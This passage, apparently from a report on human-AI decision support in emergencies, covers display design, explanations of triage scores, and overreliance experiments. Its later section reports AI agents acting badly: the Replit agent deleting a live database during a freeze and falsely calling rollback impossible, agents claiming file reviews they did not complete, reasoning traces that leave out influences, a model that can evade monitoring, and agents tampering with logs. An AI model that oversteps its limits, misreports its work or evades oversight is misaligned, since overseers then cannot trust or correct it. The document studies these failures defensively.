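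Workload ratings may also fail to reveal the harm a display causes. In the third nuclear experiment, crews reported no extra workload from the new displays, yet they noticed fewer problems in the plant. Researchers testing a display for emergencies should therefore count the problems people miss elsewhere, as well as ask how busy they felt.

One response is a layered display, which would show the dispatcher the action, its main assumption and the arrival time, and let her open the rest if she needed it. Slides from SINTEF (2018), a Norwegian research organisation, pass on design advice to emphasise critical information, play down the rest, and show each value against its expected range. Designers can also replace text with simple visual cues. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which the vehicles that can arrive soonest have the largest icons and those best suited to the task have the most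 solid ones. With such a map, an ambulance dispatcher could see at a glance why the software had not chosen the nearest vehicle.

This approach can go too far. Another design packed five kinds of information about risk and trust into a single icon. Chen and colleagues worried that users would struggle to remember all the combinations or would confuse two that looked similar.

There is some evidence that a small amount of well-chosen information helps busy people. In a study by Rovira and colleagues, green, yellow and red markings showed how reliable each source of information was. When the task became more demanding, performance dropped less for people who had these markings than for those who didn't.

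There is less evidence for the deeper layers. In one experiment from the 2022 review, adding the underlying factors behind a robot's surface display did not improve participants' awareness. A hidden layer also helps only people who open it, and they have little reason to do so when the system seems to be working. The top layer should therefore show the assumption most likely to fail in a crisis.

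A display can also save the dispatcher's attention by showing only what has changed. If Ambulance 7 switches from Station Road to Mill Lane, she could see "New route: Mill Lane, now listed as open" without rereading the whole plan. She would also know that the fact to question is whether Mill Lane is open.

The software can miss a slow change, though, depending on which earlier reading it uses for comparison. Suppose the river rises 2 centimetres between readings, which are five minutes apart, and the software reports changes of 5 centimetres or more. If it compares each reading with the one before, it will never report anything, even though the river is rising by 24 centimetres an hour. If it compares each reading with the last one the manager acknowledged, it will alert him after 15 minutes, when the rise reaches 6 centimetres.

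A screen that displays only changes would be blank both when readings are steady and when the gauge has stopped, so it needs a permanent line showing how long ago the last reading arrived and when the next is due.

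## Explaining single outputs to people short of time

A coach crashes outside the flooded town, and 30 injured passengers reach the hospital within an hour. Simple triage software uses each patient's pulse and blood pressure to estimate the chance that the patient will need intensive care within six hours. The nurse immediately sees anyone who scores 30% or more. A 71-year-old man with stomach pain scores 8%, so he would have to wait.

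The patient's score is far too low. He is bleeding internally, which would normally make his heart race, but he takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, so his pulse is a normal 84. The software has no record of his medicines.

Continuous displays suit people who follow a system for hours, but the nurse has about a minute with a man she has never met and one number to accept or reject. Designers often try to help people in her position by explaining the number.

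### Four ways to explain a triage score

| Kind of explanation | What the nurse might see |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | Average patient 20%. Normal pulse −8, normal blood pressure −4. Score 8% |
| Similar past cases | The five most similar patients all went home |
| What would have changed the answer | A pulse of 112 would have raised the score to 30% |
| Stated confidence | 92% confident that he will not need intensive care |

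SHAP, a common method for producing feature weights, calculates how much the score changes as the model receives each input. Suppose a patient's score is 20% before the model receives any inputs, 13% with the pulse alone, 17% with the blood pressure alone and 8% with both. The pulse lowers the score by 7 points if it comes first and by 9 if it comes second, so its weight is the average, −8. The same calculation gives blood pressure a weight of −4. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results.

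The weights correctly show that the low score depends mostly on the pulse, but not whether a normal pulse is good evidence about this man. LIME's formula also only approximates the model, so it may lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output.

Software finds similar cases by comparing the man's readings with those of past patients and picking the closest. It can match patients only on what it records, and most of the five probably did not take beta blockers. Five good outcomes are also weak evidence. If 20% of such patients needed intensive care, five chosen at random would all avoid it about a third of the time.

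For the third kind, often called a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for a small change to the inputs that would move the score past the threshold. Several changes might do this, such as a lower blood pressure, and the program must choose which to show. The result describes the model, not the patient. If the nurse waits for the patient's pulse to reach 112, the drug may prevent it from ever getting there.

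A stated confidence usually comes from the model's own output. Developers can calibrate it against past cases, so that advice with 92% confidence is right about 92% of the time. But calibration on ordinary patients may not hold after a coach crash. In this example the confidence figure adds no information, because it is the 8% score subtracted from 100%.

All four messages would make the score look better supported, and none mentions the missing list of medicines.

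### Working out what each person needs

An accurate explanation can still leave out what its reader needs to know. In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) therefore have an analyst work from the user's goals to the information each decision requires, as when preparing SAGAT questions. The framework sorts this information into three levels that follow Endsley's: what the system did, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do in different circumstances.

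After the crash, the triage nurse and the doctor who allocates intensive care beds might need quite different explanations from the same software:

| What the person must do | Triage nurse | Doctor allocating beds |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | This man scores 8%, from pulse and blood pressure only | Four of the 30 patients score above 30% |
| Understand | The score is low mainly because his pulse is normal. Medicines are not included | Three of the four have high scores because of low blood pressure |
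| Predict | The score may stay low if a drug keeps his pulse down | The three scores will fall if treatment restores their blood pressure |

The Army Research Laboratory's transparency model also uses three levels, but it starts with what the system can report about itself. Sanneman and Shah consider the two approaches complementary. A designer could start with everything the system can report, then use the analysis of each job to decide what to leave out. Sanneman and Shah also want designers to limit the amount of information in each message and the number of messages, since even brief explanations take time to read when a nurse gets one for each of 30 patients.

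They suggest testing an explanation with SAGAT-style questions about the system's behaviour. In their example, an engineer monitoring a planetary rover has to know its battery level, how much power it needs to reach the next site, and whether it will have enough left to work there.

The rover is an illustration, so it doesn't show that explanations designed this way lead to better decisions. The method also relies on the analyst to foresee that medicines matter. Its main advantage is that someone has to ask what the nurse needs before choosing between feature weights and similar cases. Without it, developers can easily start with whichever explanation their software already produces.

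### Experiments with wrong advice

In experiments, explanations have often made advice more convincing whether or not it was right, though supporters hope explanations will help people catch wrong advice.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier studies that had found a benefit from explanations. The AI in those studies was more accurate alone than people were with its help, so an explanation could improve results just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often. The researchers instead chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. They gave each of 1,626 online workers one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from a law school admission test.

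Everyone who had help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw its recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. When the AI was wrong about a beer review or a logic question, explaining its answer made people less accurate. This did not happen with the book reviews, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people.

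The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with doubtful advice, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. They still had to work out the right answer once they doubted the AI's.

How useful people find an explanation is a poor guide to whether it makes them more accurate. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw a version with highlights chosen by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the group that saw the highlights was no more accurate.

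Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people would catch more mistakes if the software made them think first. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, with explanations, and missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

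| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Button, own choice first, or wait | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | n/a | 49% |

The three methods reduced overreliance on the AI for this choice, with no significant differences between them, but the reduction was not significant for the full decision, which included the replacement. People who had no AI did much better on these questions than people who had it. Participants tended to rate a design lower for trust and preference when they did well on questions that the AI got wrong, so an organisation that chooses software by what its staff like may choose the wrong design.

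The effort of checking advice may explain some of these results. In experiments with mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking the advice much easier than solving the problem. An explanation such as "Assumes he takes nothing that slows the heart" does this for the nurse because she can ask the patient, while a list of weights gives her no such easy check.

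### What time pressure changes

Most of these participants could take as long as they liked, but the software forced some to wait. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles with and without time pressure and found that the pressure changed which kinds of AI help were most useful. The best kind of help also depended on how much a person tended to overrely on AI.

The timing of the advice probably matters too. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to look at a case before receiving its advice. When they had enough time afterward, they evaluated the advice better and followed it less blindly. An emergency can leave people too little time both before and after the advice arrives.

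Stress also makes explanations harder to use. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated cardiac emergency in which stressed paramedics still carried out well-practised checklist steps but communicated less well and remembered less about the case. A stressed nurse might find a familiar check such as "ask about medicines" easier than a comparison of five past patients.

### How a routine test can mislead

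Like a display, an explanation can help when the AI system is usually right and do harm when it is often wrong. Let a be the system's accuracy, c the rate at which people accept right advice, and w the rate at which they correct wrong advice. If people who reject right advice always get the answer wrong, then

accuracy with advice = a·c + (1 − a)·w.

This is the formula for displays, except that w counts only wrong advice that people replace with the right answer. If the nurse rejects the 8% score but sends the man to the wrong ward, her decision doesn't count towards w.

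Suppose a persuasive explanation raises c from 0.90 to 0.98 but lowers w from 0.5 to 0.2:

| AI accuracy | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 90% |
| 79% | 82% | 82% |
| 50% | 70% | 59% |

A hospital that tests the software on 200 ordinary patients, with the AI right about 90% of them, will probably be pleased, because the explanation leads staff to make about 14 more correct decisions when the AI is right and only six fewer when it is wrong. But the explanation does more harm than good whenever the AI's accuracy falls below about 79%, as it might after a coach crash or during an epidemic, and the nurse can't tell from the explanation that accuracy has fallen.

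In the meal experiment, the AI was right on 75% of questions. Participants picked the right ingredient 56% of the time if they saw the explanation immediately and 57% if the software made them think first. Although overall accuracy was almost the same, the published averages imply that c was about 72% in the first group and 67% in the second, while w was 8% and 27%. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, accuracy would have been about 40% with the first design and 47% with the second. People with no AI would have reached about 44%, so the first design would have been worse than having no AI.

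Hospitals could get a better estimate of w from a simulated test with many more wrong outputs than staff would normally meet. But frequent errors would make participants more careful, as they may have done in the display experiments, so w would look higher than it is on the ward. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving each person a long run of correct advice before a few errors, though they would need more people to get a reliable result.

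### Explanations in a self-driving car

Some of the strongest recent evidence for explanations involves people supervising a machine. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) used concept-based explanations, which describe a decision in categories that people recognise. (*Beyond the black box in healthcare operations* lists these as another major family of methods.) A layer added to a car's planning software scores each possible path against labels such as "Close to cyclist". In the main version, the software then chooses a path using only those scores, so the labels on the driver's screen are part of what produced the decision.

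The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone on a private track, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. But the score for the label "Approaching stopped vehicle" had risen just before the car braked, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place again.

In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, yet the cyclist label stayed below 1%. The driver gradually became more cautious and began the tests at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner received no information about cyclists and that a separate backup system had been braking to prevent a collision. Without the labels, the driver would have had little reason to suspect a problem, because the car kept stopping correctly.

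The researchers then showed 100 people online recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, pausing the recordings to ask SAGAT questions. One group saw the labels, and the other saw information about the car's movement. In surprising situations, people with the labels were better at identifying the car's inputs (by about 1.3 standard deviations), explaining its behaviour (about 1.0) and predicting what it would do (about 0.6). In unsurprising situations, the labels made no significant difference.

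The experiment is good evidence that explanations can correct a false mental model, but it did not test whether people took over in time. The labels may also have given away some answers, since someone who sees "Approaching stopped vehicle" can easily say why the car stopped. In the small study with professionals, eight of the nine participants improved. All nine were drivers or engineers from Motional, the company where several of the researchers worked.

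The labels were often wrong too. On recorded driving data, an average of only 23% of the labels the software applied were correct. Kenny and colleagues argue that wrong labels can be especially useful because they reveal what the planner has mistaken for something else. That seems right for the track, where the team could move the cone and try again, but a driver on a real road gets one attempt and has to decide immediately whether a label is correct or reflects the planner's mistake.

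### The Copenhagen dispatcher trial

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher who answers the emergency call needs to recognise it quickly and tell the caller how to give chest compressions. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AI alerts would help dispatchers in real emergencies.

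Their model analyzed calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019 and updated its estimate every second. When it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer selected at random whether to alert the dispatcher. The alert was a prominent message on the main screen, and the dispatcher could ignore it. Dispatchers who accepted it were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool did not explain its predictions.

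The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the model had suspected a cardiac arrest and records confirmed one:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

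None of the differences was statistically significant. The model itself detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. If the dispatchers had followed every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but they would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with a full emergency response, or about 28 for each extra arrest.

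The result was probably disappointing partly because only 17.8% of alerts were right. A dispatcher who had learned this would sensibly keep questioning the caller before acting. Blomberg and colleagues think that dispatchers lacked confidence in the model, and regret not giving them more training. They may be partly right, but the dispatchers recognised 93% of the cardiac arrests, so "lack of compliance" is a harsh description.

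The alert also had little room to improve recognition in these calls. Dispatchers who didn't see it recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of about 10. The difference was 2.6 points, which might be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval calculated from the published counts runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, which could matter a lot for cardiac arrest.

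The trial also does not show whether an explanation would have helped, since nobody received one. The message could have quoted the words that triggered it, such as the caller's description of strange breathing. This might have helped dispatchers dismiss false alerts and act on true ones, or it might have made all the alerts more persuasive. The main comparison left out the false alerts, so it estimates only how dispatchers responded when the model was right and does not estimate w.

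Some of the remedies that worked in the meal experiment would be hard to use here. The alert appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest on their own. If the software had waited 30 seconds to make dispatchers think first, the average alert would have arrived too late to be useful.

### Helping people judge the situation

To find out that the triage model's score is wrong, the nurse needs to know that the man takes a beta blocker, but she doesn't need to understand the model. Designers could therefore use less of her minute to explain the model and more of it to describe the patient.

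In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested a similar idea with 90 online participants who decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Some saw only charts of the proposed landing. Others first saw the conditions around it, including the positions of satellites and dust storms, and some of them also answered questions about those conditions. Everyone made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their decision.

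Participants who knew about the conditions tended to agree with the AI 80% to 95% of the time before they saw its recommendation, compared with 60% to 85% for the others. The AI was always right, so more agreement meant better decisions. After everyone had seen the recommendation, average agreement was about 90% in every group, so the background information improved people's own judgement but not the final result.

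Participants without this information changed their minds more often to match the AI, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude from this that the information reduces overreliance. The experiment can't support that conclusion because the AI was always right, so changing one's mind to match it was not overreliance. The results do suggest that people who know the situation would be better prepared if the AI stopped working, though participants had no time limit and never had to manage without it.

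Asking people to process information more actively did not always help. Some participants had to rate each landing chart as good, bad or uncertain. Their decisions did not improve significantly, and they tended to find the task more frustrating. A form that makes the nurse rate every vital sign could similarly use up her minute without revealing the beta blocker.

Relying more on human judgement reduces accuracy when the AI is better. The Copenhagen model detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers, and people in the meal experiment were less accurate overall without AI. The approach makes most sense when a person can quickly get information that the system lacks. For the man with stomach pain, the screen could show "Score 8%. Medicines not included. Ask about drugs that slow the heart." This takes little longer to read than the feature weights, and his answer would give the nurse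 a reason to override the score.

A cardiac arrest alert could also suggest a question, such as "Is he breathing normally?" Dispatchers may already ask this, so the prompt would be most useful when they have not asked or the answer was unclear. The model had only the call audio, but in about nine of ten calls in the trial, the caller was at the patient's side and could look.

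## Asking an AI system to account for its own actions

Suppose the flood control room's pump software is an agent built on a language model, and at 02:04 it sends two of the town's six pumps to Northfield, a district across the river. Unlike with the town's old siren, which nobody could ask why it stayed silent, the manager can type "Why did you move the pumps?" and get a fluent answer within seconds. Asking is his quickest way to find out, but the answer may be wrong.

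He may have three sources to consult:

| Source | What he might find | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The action log, which separate software records as the agent works | 02:03 Requests state of Station Road. No reply. 02:04 Orders pumps 4 and 5 to Northfield. Order accepted | The commands the agent sent and the replies that came back |
| The reasoning text, which the model writes before acting | "Northfield is rising fastest. Mill Lane is dry on the map, so two pumps can go" | Considerations that may have shaped the decision |
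| The answer to his question, which the model writes afterwards | "Northfield asked for help, and I confirmed that Station Road was open" | What the model generates from that question and the conversation so far |

The log contradicts the AI system's answer about the road and contains no request from Northfield. Only the reasoning text mentions the flood map, which wrongly shows Mill Lane as dry. The log is also incomplete, since an "order accepted" entry doesn't show that a lorry left the depot.

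A person explaining a decision can try to remember making it, whereas a language model generates its answer from the text it receives and the patterns it learned in training. If that text includes a log of the system's actions, the answer may be a good summary of the log, but without it the model can still produce an equally fluent account of how such events usually happen.

### The Replit case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. On 18 July he reported that the agent had deleted his live database during a freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

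When Lemkin questioned the agent, it answered that it had run commands without permission because it panicked when some database queries came back empty. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post, which describes the agent calling a rollback impossible and claiming to have destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked, even though the agent had told him that he could not get the data back.

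Lemkin knew that the database was gone, so his awareness at Endsley's level 1 was accurate. The agent's answer misled him at the higher levels, about whether the loss was permanent and what would happen next. It also ruled out the action that would fix the problem. His posts suggest that he believed the answer for about a day.

The agent's confession probably made its false claim about the backups more convincing, because someone who has just admitted to destroying months of work seems to have little reason to lie. Lemkin had grounds for doubt because he had already complained about fake data and false test results from the same agent. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim.

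Lemkin could have checked elsewhere whether a rollback would restore the database. The Stack points out that Replit's guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. But the guide also described rollback as affecting the "development environment", and Lemkin had lost a live database, so a careful reader might still have been unsure. Replit's staff could probably have settled the question, since its chief executive said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

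The rest of the confession is a mixture. A log could confirm the empty queries and the deletion, but not the panic, which is how a human engineer might explain the same mistake. Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, and the number it gave measured nothing. (Most of the public account comes from his posts and screenshots, though Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.)

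Lost data is not always recoverable. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Tom's Hardware reports that the cloud provider's system then wiped the backups too. A team can find out whether its data is recoverable by looking for the backups, but not by asking the agent.

### Final reports compared with logs

*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false completion report as one that claims more than the record of the run supports. The paper does not treat this mismatch as evidence of intentional deception. The definition is useful in an emergency because a team can check a report against a log without first deciding whether the agent lied.

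In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared 12 recent models' accounts of their work with logs of what they had done. They asked agents to review sets of files, for example to check a payments service before its release, and to describe how they had done it. The tasks were feasible, and all the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle. The researchers used the logs to identify which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

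| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file | 366 | 32% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

If no agent that read every file wrongly reported a gap, 988 reports gave readers no sign that anything was missing. Only 366 of these, or 37%, came from agents that had read every file. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read every file.

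When the researchers required six of the models to delegate work to other agents, more of the reviews covered every file, but between 83% and 100% of the incomplete reviews still hid the fact that they had not covered every file.

These rates don't apply to every task. Smyth and colleagues made their tasks demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports. They also examined only the report at the end of a task, not answers to later questions. An agent might answer more accurately when someone asks about one particular file, though the Replit case is not encouraging.

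False reports also occur in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, a count that excludes any false report the developer believed. That share grew over time, even though episodes as a whole became less common.

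### Whether the reasoning text mentions what mattered

Reasoning text has one advantage over a later answer because the model writes it before acting and can use it to decide what to do. The text may still be unfaithful, because it can omit something that influenced the model.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this in 2025 by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. The method works like this:

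1. Researchers ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C.
3. If the model switches to C, they assume that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both are now old models. Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched its answer to match the hint, the rate of mentioning the hint ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best.

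These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's version and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints. Chua and Evans (2025) measured 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. The scoring method also matters, since one AI judge rated 69.7% of Young's cases as faithful, while a combination of keyword rules and other AI judges rated 82.6% of them as faithful. A team therefore can't treat a published figure as the chance that the reasoning text it reads during a crisis is complete.

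Models mentioned the hint 79% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 36% of the time when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. In a long incident, much of the conversation is the agent's own earlier statements, so an old mistake could easily influence a new decision without appearing in the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with no hints added.

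The final answer usually reveals much less than the reasoning text does. Young searched the reasoning texts and answers for words connected with the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and zero. He interprets this as systematic suppression, but the models may have left out the hints simply because the questions asked them to choose an answer, not to explain what influenced it. Keyword counts are also approximate. Even so, someone who reads only the answer will often miss an influence that the model wrote down in its reasoning.

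Newer models can be harder to check. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely released model, reported lower monitorability than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing, here by reading its reasoning text. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers pushed it to, although it was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a stronger phrase from the model's technical documentation, "a substantial decrease". A control room that relies on reasoning text should recheck it after each update, because the new model may do the job better but write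 down less of what people need to see.

### What the reasoning text is good for

An incomplete account can still contain the important facts. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that people should treat reasoning text more as a scratchpad than as a confession. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it has to work through a difficult one in writing.

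METR tested this by adding clues to mathematics problems that the models could not solve unaided, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer plainly, while others were as indirect as a puzzle. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's, which required the model to acknowledge the hint, but it is closer to what an investigator needs.

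METR also had an AI model read another model's reasoning and judge whether that model had used a clue. The judge caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. If only one run in 100 used a clue, about four in five flags would be false, so the method is better suited to investigating a known failure than to screening every run. The result may not hold for Astra, because the models tested were from 2025 or earlier and METR had prompted them to use the clues.

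Reasoning text is harder for people to use than for software, and its format affects how well people can check it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a study in which 50 people saw reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats, some of it with a planted error. Plain step-by-step text helped them most to detect errors and locate them. They preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but with these they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong. The problems took about four steps on average, far fewer than an agent may write during a flood.

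Longer texts take more effort to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the raw reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 as less interpretable and more demanding than summaries or explanations of it. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also found long reasoning overwhelming, and some turned to web searches to check individual steps. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people who read flawed reasoning and missed the error trusted the model almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

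A summary would save the manager time but might omit the one line about the flood map. Searching the full text for "Mill Lane" would take him a few seconds and avoid that problem.

### A working order during an incident

For the two missing pumps, the team could proceed like this:

1. The forecaster saves the log and the reasoning text somewhere the agent can't change them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents in the Hugging Face intrusion tried to tamper with logs, so a log that an agent can edit is not independent evidence.
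2. She reads the latest commands while the radio operator calls Northfield to ask whether the pumps have arrived.
3. She searches the reasoning text for the assumptions behind the move, finds "Mill Lane is dry on the map", and compares it with the field crew's report.
4. The manager questions the agent, and the team tests each claim in its answer.

In step 4, "Which orders did you send after 02:00, and what replies came back?" is a better question than "Why did you do that?" because the forecaster can compare the answer with the log. If the agent mentions a request from Northfield, the radio operator can ask Northfield about it.

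The team should be most careful with an answer that rules something out, such as "the data cannot be restored". Suppose rebuilding a database takes 100 hours, while copying what remains and trying a rollback takes half an hour. Even if the agent is right 99 times in 100, the 1% chance of avoiding the rebuild saves an hour on average, which is twice as long as the attempt takes. A rollback discards later changes, so the copy preserves any that the team may need.

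When there are only seconds to act, the manager can reasonably ask the agent first while the forecaster opens the log. If the agent answers that pump 5 is heading for a flooded road, the radio operator should call the driver immediately, since a false warning would only mean one unnecessary phone call.

Trusting the log over the agent's report is the best-supported part of this order, because Smyth and colleagues found many reports that the logs contradicted. The evidence for reading the reasoning text before asking the agent is weaker. Young's keyword counts support it, but they come from multiple-choice questions, and a tired forecaster may get little from 40 pages of reasoning. The order as a whole is a judgement, since none of these studies compared ways for teams to investigate a live incident. Researchers could make that comparison in a simulated flood by letting half the teams question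 the agent immediately, giving the other half the log first, and measuring how long each team takes to find the pumps.

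## Roles, communication and training for AI failures

Finding two missing pumps takes several people. One has to read the log and another has to phone Northfield, while a third keeps watching the river. If the team hasn't settled who does what, all four people in the control room may crowd round the same screen.

Much of the experimental evidence on human-AI teamwork comes from a drone simulator in Arizona, where Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and others have run a long series of studies.

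### Two people and an AI pilot

In the simulator, a team of three flies a drone past a series of targets and photographs them. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and height limits at each target. The pilot flies the drone. The photographer works the camera and knows what height and speed each photo needs. Nobody has all the information, so they exchange it by text chat. For each target, the exchange should go in this order:

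1. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target and its limits.
2. The pilot and the photographer agree on a height and speed.
3. The photographer tells the other two whether the photo is good, so that they can move on.

Team members can push information by volunteering it before anyone asks, or pull it by requesting it. Pushing usually saves time. For example, a drone pilot who already knows the limits can start climbing before the drone reaches the target.

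*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) compared 30 teams over five 40-minute missions. The pilot was an AI on some teams, a third inexperienced person on others, and on the rest a member of the research staff who volunteered and requested information at the right moments. The AI pilot simulated human memory and attention and was not a modern language model.

| Average | AI pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
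|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (teams start with 1,000 points and lose some) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (same method) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The teams with an AI pilot scored about as well as the novice teams, since the difference between 293 and 249 was not statistically significant. But the teams with an AI pilot took longer on each target, gave fewer status updates and had to repeat requests more often. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the field, treats the shortage of volunteered information as especially important, because volunteering information shows that a team can anticipate its members' needs.

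The AI teams asked fewer questions about each other's status than the novice teams did. In the published averages, novice teams asked 14.2 times in the first mission and 7.4 times in the last, presumably because they had learned what to volunteer. The AI teams asked between five and six times in both. Cooke and colleagues describe the AI teams as pulling information (asking for it) more than pushing it (volunteering it), but these averages suggest a slightly different description. It seems more accurate to say that the AI teams exchanged less information and had more trouble getting it across.

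The experiment's own instructions may have caused part of the trouble. The AI pilot could not handle all the ways people write, so the researchers gave the human participants message templates and warned them against abbreviations and misspellings. People who have to compose every message carefully will probably volunteer less information.

The AI pilot also stopped responding in four missions, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. This is a standard way to handle missing data, but it leaves the worst AI failures out of the comparison. If there were ten AI teams, with 50 missions between them, counting those four missions as zero would give an average score of about 270. That is still above the novices' score, so the main result would stand.

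The simulator study also tested awareness by introducing surprises, such as a new target, and recording whether the right people responded, much as the CAST method does. The odds that an expert team would deal with a surprise were about four times those of a novice team and seven times those of an AI team. The expert pilots had no better equipment than anyone else, but they asked for and passed on information on time. A designer could in principle build this behavior into software.

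People also communicate differently when they merely believe that a colleague is an AI system. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half the teams that their human pilot was synthetic. The navigators and photographers in those teams made more suggestions to their colleagues, which the researchers interpreted as a wish for more control. But these participants also liked the pilot more, and they reported less workload in later missions.

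### When the pilot fails on purpose

*Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* (Harrison, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 22 teams and ten missions. A trained experimenter played the AI pilot from a script so that the failures would happen on schedule. The other two team members thought the pilot was software.

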